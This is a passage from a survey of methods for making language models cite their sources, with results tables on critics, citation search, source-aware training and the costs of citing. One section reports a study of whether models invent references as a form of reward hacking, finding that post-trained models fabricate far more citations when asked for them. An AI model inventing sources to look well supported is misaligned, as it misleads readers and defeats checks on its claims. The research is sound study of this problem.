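|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43.4 | 85.2 |
| No diagnosis | 38.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4's verdict on the whole answer, no labels for single citations | 40.2 | 81.1 |
| No irrelevance label | 39.9 | 82.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 80.6 |
| No improvement reward | 42.0 | 81.6 |
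| No examples written by the model itself during training | 41.1 | 81.5 |

Locating the error seems to matter. Citation F1 fell when the model received no diagnosis, and a general verdict on the answer recovered less than a third of that loss. The irrelevance label also made answers more correct, probably because a well-supported sentence can still be irrelevant to the question.

Two people checked the automatic labels for 400 ASQA samples and found more than 90% accurate. The developers then graded the model's own diagnoses against those labels rather than human judgements. The final citation scores, however, came from a different checker from the one used in training. FineRef's skill also carried over to new questions about as well as CaLF's. After training on ELI5, FineRef scored 81.3 on ASQA and CaLF scored 79.5.

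### Prompting for feedback

Training a critic takes many labelled examples, but a capable general model can also criticise a draft on request. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, used this approach to answer questions about scientific literature, with a collection of 45 million open-access papers. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the work, which Ai2, a research institute, developed with the University of Washington. The 2024 preprint describes the process:

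1. The model drafts a cited answer from the retrieved passages.
2. The same model writes up to three comments on the draft, for instance that it covers results from only one type of task. If something is missing, the model also writes a search query.
3. It revises the answer for each comment in turn, using any new passages.
4. It checks whether every claim that needs a citation has one, and adds missing citations from the passages.

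Asai and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained for the task. They tested it on 100 computer science questions, removing one step at a time. In reranking, the last step in the table, a separate model sorts the retrieved passages by relevance before the writing starts.

| Version of OpenScholar | GPT-4o, correctness | GPT-4o, citation F1 | 8B model, correctness | 8B model, citation F1 |
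|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| No feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| No final citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| No reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |

Feedback raised GPT-4o's citation F1 by 8.5 points, but the smaller model cited slightly better without it. The smaller model had learned from answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama produced with the whole process, so that it could write good answers without the feedback steps. It may have had less to correct, or it may have been worse at critiquing its own answers. Revision can also make answers worse. When the researchers compared first drafts with final answers for the training data, their judge model rated the first draft better about 20% of the time, because revision had changed too much or added repetition.

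The final check helped both models, even though it used no new evidence. A missing citation is much easier to notice than a misread passage, so this improvement doesn't show that the models could recognise their own misreadings. Some of the gain may come from the scoring. Asai and colleagues found that sentences without a citation were often supported by a citation in a neighbouring sentence, but the score counts them as unsupported. Repeating that citation would raise the score without giving the reader any new evidence.

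Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used the 8-billion-parameter model. They preferred GPT-4o's answer without retrieval only 32% of the time. These preferences are weak evidence about self-checking because the scientists judged whole answers. In a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, only 9% mentioned citations, while 29% mentioned how much the answer covered.

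### Searching for the paper a claim should cite

A model judging citations needs enough information to recognise a good one. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CiteGuard*, tested GPT-4o as a judge on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers with one citation removed from each. GPT-4o accepted the correct citation only 16 to 17% of the time when it saw the cited work's abstract, and 36 to 38% when it saw the full text. It never accepted a wrong citation, but a system that deleted every citation it rejected would lose most of the good ones. Choi and colleagues attribute the rejections to limited knowledge of the field, which could lead the judge to reject a correct source over small differences in terminology.

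CiteGuard searches for a paper that the excerpt could cite, rather than judging a given citation. ATTRICITE's developers used the same task for training. At each step, a language model chooses whether to search titles and abstracts, search the text of many papers at once, look for a phrase in one paper, or read the sentences around the excerpt. It selects a paper when it finds a suitable one.

| System | Correct paper found (CiteME) |
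|---|---|
| CiteAgent, an earlier system, with GPT-4o | 35.4% |
| CiteGuard with GPT-4o | 45.1% |
| CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 | 59.7% |
| CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% |
| People | 69.2% |

The choice of language model mattered more than the new search actions, since replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 added 23 points. Searching the text of papers was the more useful of the two main additions. Kimi-K2 reached 57.7% accuracy with text search alone, 53.1% with only the action for reading the surrounding sentences, and 59.7% with both.

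As with ATTRICITE's reward, only the paper that the original author cited counts as correct. Choi and colleagues therefore had at least two experts judge whether the alternatives that CiteGuard suggested gave equal or stronger evidence. By this standard, Kimi-K2's first suggestion was acceptable 71.6% of the time. The experts agreed in 72.7% of cases, so some of these judgements were uncertain.

A developer could use a search like CiteGuard's to check a model's citations, but finding a different paper wouldn't prove the original citation wrong. The test excerpts came from published papers, so the test doesn't show how often CiteGuard would catch or repair a bad citation in a model's own answer. On 50 additional samples, which included biology, physics, mathematics and long paragraphs, CiteGuard found 42.6% of the expected papers, only three percentage points more than CiteAgent.

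### When does checking help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving the critic new evidence. OpenScholar's feedback test comes closest, but removing the feedback also removed the extra searches it prompted. The 8.5-point gain with GPT-4o could therefore come from better criticism, better evidence or both. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on CiteME doubled when it could read the full text, which suggests that lack of access to the source can limit a critic as much as poor judgement does.

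*VeriCite* compares self-checking with a separate checker more directly. It normally uses an entailment model to check its statements. When the language model that wrote the answer did the checking instead, the citations were worse. With DeepSeek-R1 as the checker, they were about as good as with the entailment model. These results fit the worry that a model repeats its own misreadings, but the answering models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they may just have been poor judges of any text. The citation scores also come from an entailment checker, which may favour a system that uses one.

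A separate checker can't make up for missing sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested three repairs on a 4-billion-parameter research agent that runs on a laptop. After a separate model checked the draft, the agent deleted weak claims, rewrote them or changed their citations. All three raised the share of cited claims with support by similar amounts, but they also reduced the number of expected papers that the answer cited. On a measure that multiplies support by citation coverage, no repair beat the original draft.

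It worked better to show the agent more of each source before it wrote. When Chaganti increased the text from 400 to 1,500 characters per source, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58% on 63 tasks. The agent also made more claims, so the increase didn't come from writing less. The combined measure rose only from 0.18 to 0.22, because the search still missed more than half of the expected papers. Chaganti measured support with an entailment model, though a second checker confirmed the increase.

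Repairs also take more computation than reading a little more text, which added about 235 tokens to the agent's output. The next table lists the extra work the other systems require. OpenScholar's number of calls follows from its steps, as does Self-RAG's number of candidates, since Self-RAG keeps two partial answers at a time and extends each with five passages.

| System | Extra work | Published cost |
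|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Up to ten candidates for each sentence | – |
| FineRef | A diagnosis and a second full answer | – |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | Up to five more calls to the model, plus searches | $0.05 per question, compared with $0.01 for one answer from retrieved passages |
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | The same | $0.003 per question, compared with $0.0001 for untrained Llama with retrieved passages |
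| CiteGuard | Several searches and about 15,000 to 19,000 tokens of reading for each citation | $0.005 per citation with DeepSeek-R1, $0.12 with GPT-4o |

Self-RAG can process its passages in parallel, so ten passages need not take ten times as long as one. OpenScholar's revisions have to run one after another, because each starts from the previous version. Choi and colleagues also had CiteGuard read whole papers instead of searching within them. With Kimi-K2, this raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.1% but more than doubled the number of tokens used. Checking ten citations with CiteGuard would cost about five cents with DeepSeek-R1 and $1.20 with GPT-4o, which was less accurate.

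## Can a model cite what it learned in training, without retrieval?

Most of the methods described so far give a model its sources or search for them. Without retrieval, a model has only its parameters to draw on, and ordinary training leaves little trace in them of where a fact came from. In pretraining, the first stage of training, predicting the next word rarely requires identifying the source document, so a model can learn a fact without learning its source. It also learns what references look like, so when asked for one, it can combine a likely author, year and title into a reference that may not exist.

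*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without search. The model scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations named the right paper. The scoring was strict because it accepted only one paper per question. On ASQA, where the answers come from Wikipedia, 23% of the model's citations supported their claims. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess than paper titles because they are usually the name of the article's subject.

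### Do models invent more sources when someone asks for them?

A model may invent references because it doesn't know the real ones, but post-training may also encourage it to. Post-training is the fine-tuning, and often reinforcement learning, that turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant. If this training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to make them up. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

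Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and analysis plan recorded before any model answered a question. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third were about well-known work, a third were about real but rarely cited work, and a third were about things that don't exist and so had no correct source.

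Twelve open models from three families answered from memory. Each family included a base model and three later versions saved during post-training. Each model answered every question under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in all. A program looked up the citations in legal and scientific databases, and a judge model with web search examined those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and an answer with no citations counted as honest.

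Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The pattern was similar in all three subjects. The drop doesn't show that the base models cited more accurately, because they often gave no citations even when asked. Across all prompts, 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its final version.

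A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented sources. To control for length, Naboulsi also asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning citations or sources. With this prompt, 45.5% of the post-trained models' answers were fabricated, 28.4 points fewer than with the request for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the increase.

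These figures include a correction. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but only 12 of 20 such citations checked by hand were real. The judge model then re-examined 6,852 of them. Without this correction, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points, and the 28.4-point difference would be 12.6.

Post-training also raised fabrication across all prompts. On the questions about rarely cited work, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, and the last two versions differed little.

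Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on these questions. A model is unlikely to know the right source for either a rarely cited work or one that doesn't exist, so a lack of knowledge alone would poorly explain a difference in its behavior between the two. The study did not find the predicted pattern, but with twelve models it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

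When asked for citations, the three original base models gave fewer fabricated answers, but the Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of the added models, gave more, rising from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. With all fifteen models, the difference between base and post-trained models was still 41.5 points, because the increase in the post-trained models hardly changed.

Another experiment tested which answers a careless evaluator would reward, using a simple scoring model that saw only surface features such as the number and format of citations. The scoring model scored a final model's answer higher than a base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. Its scores therefore depended mostly on the number of citations, whereas the training rewards described earlier also depend on whether the sources support the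 claims.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A reward for citing more sources could produce these results, but so could ordinary instruction-following, since a model asked for sources it doesn't know has to invent them to comply. The length-matched prompt doesn't separate these explanations, and researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards to do so.

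The exact rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, the judging process flagged 78% of the invented ones, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged were real. Naboulsi did the hand-checking alone. The differences between prompts and models are more reliable than the percentages for any one group.

The internal state of one 8-billion-parameter model contained information about which of its citations were invented. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on that state as the model processed its own citations, then tested the classifier on new questions. Given one real and one invented citation, it would identify the invented one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained to recognise false statements in general did no better than chance. Developers might be able to use such a classifier to flag doubtful references, but it can't supply the right ones.

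### Attaching an identifier to each document

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to link facts to the documents it learned them from. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on documents that contained their own identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of the supporting document. The fine-tuning questions came from half the documents, and the main test used questions about the other half.

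The 100,000 documents were artificial. Each mixed facts about two to four invented people, such as where they worked or studied, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname. For example, the answer to where Lora Johnston works is Microsoft Teams, and the source is document "bro-goo-aus-joh".

Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better than putting it only at the end of a document. When it appeared only at the end, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole text, but a question gives the model just one fact. With the identifier repeated, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, its first choice was right for 39.8%.

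Repeating the identifier throughout each document increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. More identifiers improved citations but left the model less natural text to learn from. An alternative that added less text was to put the identifier only at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also produced usable citations and harmed the model's English less, but it made the answers longer.

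The model also needed to train on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the facts were copied into other documents instead, the answers improved but the citations did not. Khalifa and colleagues also had to prevent the model from attending across document boundaries during training. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save time, and this had led the model to link identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.

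### Real documents and rewritten facts

Real documents are longer than these artificial ones, and the same fact often appears in several of them in different words. Huang and colleagues tested their method, CitePretrain, on about 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. They used titles as identifiers and had a language model write new ones where the originals were missing or duplicated. Titles were much easier to learn than numbers. In a preliminary test, a small model picked the right title for a paper's text 53% of the time and the right number 2% of the time.

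Adding the title to the end of each stretch of text, which they call passive indexing, achieved little. Their alternative, active indexing, also trains the model on machine-written questions and answers of two kinds:

- **From source to fact:** a language model picks out people, places or concepts in a document, then writes questions that name the document and ask about them.
- **From fact to source:** a search program finds related passages in different documents, and a language model writes a question that draws on them, with an answer that cites their titles.

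This added about seven times as much text as the original collection contained. A final round of fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions with citations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered without access to any documents.

| Question set | Documents | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, active | Correctness, passive | Correctness, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
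| ASQA | Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| RepliQA | Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 31.9 |

The gains were largest where the model couldn't predict the title, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. Some errors were obvious, such as when the model gave a reasonable answer about why online communities break down as they grow but cited a document about the far right in Canada. Larger models did better, and Qwen2.5-14B reached a citation precision of 30.8 on RepliQA.

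Huang and colleagues trained models on the RepliQA documents alone to find out why active indexing worked. Repeating the same text raised a model's accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6% at naming a document given its full text, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% at naming the source of its own answers. With active indexing, the two accuracies were 95.2% and 54.2%. Training on reworded facts without practice in using titles helped less than active indexing. Citations were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original collection.

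The model did more than pick the title closest in meaning to the question and answer. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles were closer than the correct one. Citation precision was 56% when the correct title was easy to guess and 40% when it was very hard. These scores are higher than the 24.4 in the table, probably because the model had fewer documents to memorize and more added text about each.

After the model trained on such a narrow collection, its accuracy on a separate set of trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 50.5%, even after fine-tuning for that task. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 50.8%, when the documents had no titles, so the drop seems to come from the narrow subject matter rather than the citation training.

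### Teaching a model to quote from memory

A model can also make its claims easier to check by repeating sentences from a trusted source word for word. *Verifiable by Design* introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains models to do this. The method builds on the QUIP-Score, Weller and colleagues' measure of copied text.

The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, without being given any passages. A program scores the answers by how much of their text appears in Wikipedia, then pairs answers of similar length in which one quotes more than the other. Preference optimisation then trains the model on these pairs. The pairs use the model's own answers instead of Wikipedia paragraphs so that the quoted text would fit the question and the surrounding sentences.

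The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Overlap measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

| Method | Quoted text, Natural Questions | Quoted text, ELI5 | Overlap, Natural Questions | Overlap, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.9% | 26.8% | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Prompt to use only Wikipedia | 36.2% | 28.0% | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Most quoted of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% | 23.3 | 18.7 |
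| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% | 24.2 | 18.3 |

Quote-Tuning, which needs only one generated answer, increased quoting more than choosing among 32 did. Quoting also increased on ELI5, which was not used in training. In continuations of Wikipedia passages, the quoted share rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. Newer models gained less on Natural Questions, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.0% to 43.0%.

The quality of the answers changed little. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although slightly fewer were informative. Scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell by less than two points each. In one example, the original model said LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

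Quoted text is not a citation, though, because the answer doesn't identify the article it came from. The QUIP-Score also can't distinguish one long quotation from many short fragments. Fragments from different articles could combine into a false sentence, as they could in GopherCite's quotes.

A separate search could find the articles after the model answers. Huang and colleagues mention OLMoTrace, a tool that finds exact matches between passages in a model's answer and documents in training sets of several trillion tokens. A model that quotes more would give such a tool more text to match, but an exact match doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that document.

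### What can these methods promise compared with retrieval?

Source-aware training and CitePretrain can guarantee that a cited document exists, because they allow the model to output only identifiers from a known list, but they can't guarantee that the document supports the claim. Quote-Tuning makes quotation more common, but it can't guarantee word-for-word accuracy, which a system can enforce when it has the source document.

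A CitePretrain citation names a whole document, and the scientific papers in the CitePretrain collection average about 5,000 tokens, so a reader or program checking a claim still has to fetch the document and find the relevant passage. A retrieval system can show the passage it retrieved. It can also take in new documents just by adding them to its index, whereas a CitePretrain model needs more training.

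Retrieval doesn't ensure that a citation shows where a claim came from, as Abbas and colleagues found when models cited retrieved passages for claims they had produced from memory. Citing without retrieval doesn't ensure it either, because a model trained to name a supporting document may have learned the fact elsewhere. This is unlikely with Khalifa and colleagues' invented people, whose details each appeared in only one document. It is much more likely with Wikipedia, which the CitePretrain models had probably been trained on long before the researchers added the titles. Neither study tested whether the cited document had influenced the answer.

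Memory is most useful when retrieval is poor. On RepliQA, Huang and colleagues compared answers from memory with answers based on five retrieved documents. With a good retriever, 62.2% of the document-based answers were correct, compared with 31.9% of those from memory. When most of the documents came from a weaker retriever, the document-based score fell to 19.8%, while the memory score was unaffected. A combined system used only the documents when it classified them as sufficient, and otherwise used both. It scored 62.5% with the good retriever and 32.9% with the poorer documents.

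## What do citations cost in readability, completeness and time?

A system can often raise its citation scores by staying closer to the wording of its sources, leaving out facts it can't support, or doing more work on each question. As a result, the prose may be stiff, the answer may be incomplete or missing, or the user may wait longer. Having to cite can also make the answer less accurate. Some of these drawbacks come with any citation, but most arise only with particular methods.

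### From quotation to free paraphrase

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin measured what readers gain and lose as an answer moves away from its sources' wording. They compared five kinds of output on 480 questions: ordinary search queries, queries that asked for an explanation a third-grader could follow, questions that combine several facts, and medical questions.

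| Kind of output | Relation to its sources | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets | A list of extracts, as in a search engine | 236 |
| Quoted | Exact quotes with a few linking words | 57 |
| Paraphrased | The same information in new words | 60 |
| Entailed | Only what follows from the sources, but condensed and with conclusions drawn | 33 |
| Abstractive | May add claims that have no source | 38 |

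GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from the source passages and then rewrote them in the three freer styles, so differences in the search can't explain the results. The researchers also tested GPT-4 answering from memory, with a Google tool adding citations afterwards, and Google's Gemini chatbot as it was in August and September 2024. Thirty-one crowdworkers in the United States rated fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3 and judged the citations, while the researchers timed each check.

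Fluency and usefulness rose as the wording became freer. The paper reports that usefulness rose by up to 200% from the snippets to the freest answers. On a scale from 1 to 3, that would require every rating to go from the lowest to the highest, so the percentage probably comes from rescaled scores, and the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Depending on the type of question, 19 to 31% of quoted answers fell short of the top rating for usefulness. Many were too long, and those written for third-graders often kept words like "bicameral". When the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer gave the nationality of each film and director but left out the conclusion that the countries were different.

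The share of properly cited sentences fell to 43.4% for GPT-4 with the Google tool and 15.0% for Gemini. Checking each sentence took more than 40% longer when the quotes were reworded without removing anything, and some of the freest answers took three times as long to check as quoted ones.

Citing doesn't have to make answers less useful. Readers found the entailed answers about as fluent and useful as Gemini's, even though the entailed answers had more than five times the share of properly cited sentences. The checking time is harder to avoid, because a reader who can't match exact words has to compare meanings. Usefulness in this study means how helpful an answer seemed, since the crowdworkers often couldn't tell whether it was correct.

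### Why early search engines looked worse when they cited better

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found a conflict between useful answers and accurate citations in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to four commercial systems in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators rated the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5 and checked the citations. The last column shows how closely the wording of supported statements matched the cited pages.

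| System (2023) | Usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

The correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the systems copy from the pages they cite. A copied sentence is almost always supported by its page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

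The correlation rests on only four systems, whose usefulness ratings span less than a third of a point. Citation recall doesn't follow the same pattern. If YouChat is left out because it cited very little, the systems with higher recall were also the more useful ones. The later Stanford experiment suggests that the conflict between citation precision and usefulness was avoidable. When GPT-4 rewrote selected quotes into answers, 95 to 100% of citations supported at least part of their sentence, however free the wording. Both studies describe systems that companies have long since replaced.

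### Omitted facts and declined questions

Omissions are easiest to see when the answer is a list. *C²-Cite* (2026) compares many of the methods described earlier on one model, Llama-3-8B. For QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, correctness is the share of expected items found, and finding five is enough for a full score.

| Method (Llama-3-8B) | ASQA, citation F1 | ASQA, correctness | QAMPARI, citation F1 | QAMPARI, correctness |
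|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 57.9 | 38.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Snippets in the prompt | 67.8 | 20.2 | 29.3 | 7.7 |
| Planning with questions | 69.9 | 40.8 | 26.2 | 3.4 |
| Self-RAG | 47.0 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 1.4 |
| FRONT | 72.0 | 42.8 | 27.6 | 9.5 |
| C2-Cite | 75.3 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 13.8 |

On QAMPARI, every method that cited better than the ordinary prompt also found fewer of the expected items, probably because each item needs its own citation, so a shorter list is easier to support. Huang and colleagues' model also listed fewer correct items when they trained it with citation rewards alone. But three of these methods improved both citation and completeness on ASQA, and ChatGPT improved both on QAMPARI when Gao and colleagues gave it summaries. The C2-Cite team ran the rival methods themselves, so the table may understate those methods' performance.

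Models can also omit information because they read only part of a document. Zhang and colleagues, who developed LongCite, gave GLM-4 either a whole document or only the sentences a search had selected. With the selected sentences, citation F1 rose from 65.4 to 79.1. But a few dozen sentences can't represent a long report, and on summaries of government reports the correctness score, which also covers completeness, fell from 59.4 to 29.0.

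Checking statements before they reach the reader seems to have a smaller downside. *VeriCite* reports that removing the entailment check hardly changed correctness on ASQA, so the check had not been discarding many correct answers.

A system can also decline to answer, as GopherCite did when its best answer scored too low. Requiring evidence makes some refusals unavoidable, because the sources may not contain any. Strict formatting rules add more. Yeginbergen and colleagues required an exact quote and a document identifier after every claim, let the model retry up to three times, and replaced answers that still failed with refusals. On ASQA, about 40% of answers were replaced, even though they had already removed questions whose documents lacked explicit evidence. Refusals aren't always due to citation requirements, though. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of Liu and colleagues' questions, while the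 other three engines declined almost none. NeevaAI showed its answers above ordinary search results, so it could decline and leave users with those results.

### The same model with and without citations

Comparisons between products can't show whether citing makes answers less accurate, because the models differ in far more than how often they cite. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), research agents that produced more citations scored lower on factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%, while OpenAI's models, which cited most, scored 39 to 59%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no such pattern. Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its answers and was 93.7% accurate, while GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% and was 85.0% accurate.

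A better test asks the same model the same questions with and without requiring citations. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with seven models and long documents, removing the citation markers before GPT-4o graded the answers. All seven models did worse on average when they had to cite. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell only from 78.3 to 77.6. GPT-4o's largest drop was on summaries, from 61.3 to 46.0.

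The researchers blame the unfamiliar format. That explanation fits LongCite's results, where models answered more correctly after practising citation. C2-Cite's science examples had the opposite effect, so training doesn't always prevent the loss of correctness.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on newer models in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. The questions were about videos, and each citation had to give a time span. WorldSense mainly tests whether a model recognises images and sounds, while Video-MMMU requires more reasoning.

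| Accuracy without → with citations | WorldSense | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 → 66.5 | 84.2 → 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 → 66.2 | 86.8 → 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4 → 70.0 | 85.3 → 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 57.0 → 54.0 | 45.0 → 40.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 56.5 → 61.0 | 53.0 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 50.0 → 48.0 | 53.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 47.0 → 49.0 | 51.0 → 60.0 |
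| Molmo2 | 41.0 → 40.0 | 50.5 → 44.3 |

Citing seems to have made no consistent difference to accuracy in Wan and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that it slightly hurts simple recognition and helps with complex reasoning. Averaged over the eight models in their table, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on WorldSense and fell by 0.2 on Video-MMMU. Each set had about 100 questions, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. No change exceeded 1.4 points for the two Gemini 3 models, which were the newest in the comparison but are no longer the latest.

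Stricter methods did reduce accuracy. Wan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash break its reasoning into a program of small steps and check each step against the video. On WorldSense, this raised their combined citation score by an average of 9.6 points and lowered accuracy by 7.4. Adding the citations afterwards didn't affect accuracy, because the answer stayed the same. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's citation score on WorldSense from 51.7 to 65.2 but lowered it on Video-MMMU from 41.8 to 36.9, where it tended to attach reasoning steps to arbitrary moments.

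Small models can lose much more accuracy. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite a time span after each sentence. Its accuracy on 300 video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%, and only 31% of its answers contained a valid citation. On audio questions, about a quarter of the answers with a time span repeated the example from the instructions.

For text, Yeginbergen and colleagues report that citations mostly improved scores. Using Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they compared three ways of adding citations with answers that had none. On short factual questions in biomedicine, the score rose from 36.7 to between 42.2 and 52.6. But this score measures word overlap with a reference answer, which may favour a model that stays close to its sources. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, the answers without citations scored 38.6, below what random guessing would normally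 score, so some of the improvement probably reflects a weak baseline. On summaries in another collection, ExpertQA, citations changed the score by less than a point.

The size of the citation unit also made little difference to accuracy, as Wang and colleagues found.

*Cite Before You Speak* (2025) describes a commercial shopping assistant that used one prompt for several features. Adding citation instructions to the prompt made other features worse, and the model sometimes cited where no citation belonged. The developers solved this by keeping the citation instructions separate and reusing the stored computation for the rest of the prompt. In a two-week trial with over 10 million customers, better-grounded answers raised engagement by 3 to 10%. The trial didn't measure accuracy, but its results don't suggest that the citations put customers off.

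### Computation

Citation markers are short, so a model that cites as it writes needs little extra output. It has to read its sources, but any system that answers from documents has to do that anyway. The large costs come from extra attempts, checks and revisions, which made OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o five times as expensive.

The time it takes to add citations after writing depends on the method. CiteFix's word matching was about a hundred times as fast as having a language model reassign the citations. Saxena and colleagues found moderate delays for citing after writing and much longer ones for their advanced method of citing during writing, so a second pass isn't necessarily slower.

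With training, the developer spends the time up front, and the resulting model can be fast to run. C2-Cite's trained model processed more questions per second than FRONT, planning or the snippet prompt.

Letting a model reason longer doesn't reliably improve its citations. When Wan and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning effort from low to high on WorldSense, its citation score rose by 6.1 points and its accuracy by 7.4. But Gemini 3 Flash's citation score fell from 69.7 at minimal effort to 64.4 at high effort.

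Reading a model's attention to find the sources it relied on needs no extra runs, and OmniTrace extends this approach to audio and video. Yan and colleagues compared it with removing each part of the input in turn, which needs 16 to 41 extra runs. They hid the parts each method picked out and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the drop for OmniTrace was 77 to 96% as large as the drop for the removal method. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, it was only about a quarter as large for documents with images, until the researchers tuned OmniTrace on data from that model.

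### The main methods side by side

The table gives one published result for each family of methods. The rows don't form a ranking, because the models, questions and measures differ. People judged the results marked with an asterisk, and the others come from automatic checkers or comparison with fixed answer lists. ReClaim's score is probably too high, because the checker that graded it also selected its training examples.

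| Method | Model, year and test | Change in citation quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and selection (GopherCite) | Gopher, 2022, ELI5 | Plausible and supported answers: 36.4% → 66.9%* | 33,242 rated pairs; 16 drafts per question |
| Reasoning steps in the prompt (Ji and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-70B, 2024, ASQA | Recall: 63.7 → 69.1 | Longer output; results vary with the wording |
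| Best of four answers (Gao and colleagues) | ChatGPT, 2023, ASQA | Recall: 74.7 → 79.3* | Four answers per question |
| Evidence before each claim (ReClaim) | Llama-3-8B, 2024, ExpertQA | Recall: 51.4 → 90.1 | Correctness: 20.2 → 14.0 |
| Searching and editing afterwards (RARR) | PaLM, 2022, factual answers | Supported sentences: 35.4% → 43.4%* | Several searches and model calls; some harmful edits |
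| Machine-written examples (LongCite) | Llama-3.1-8B, 2024, LongBench-Cite | F1: 19.7 → 72.0 | 44,600 training examples |
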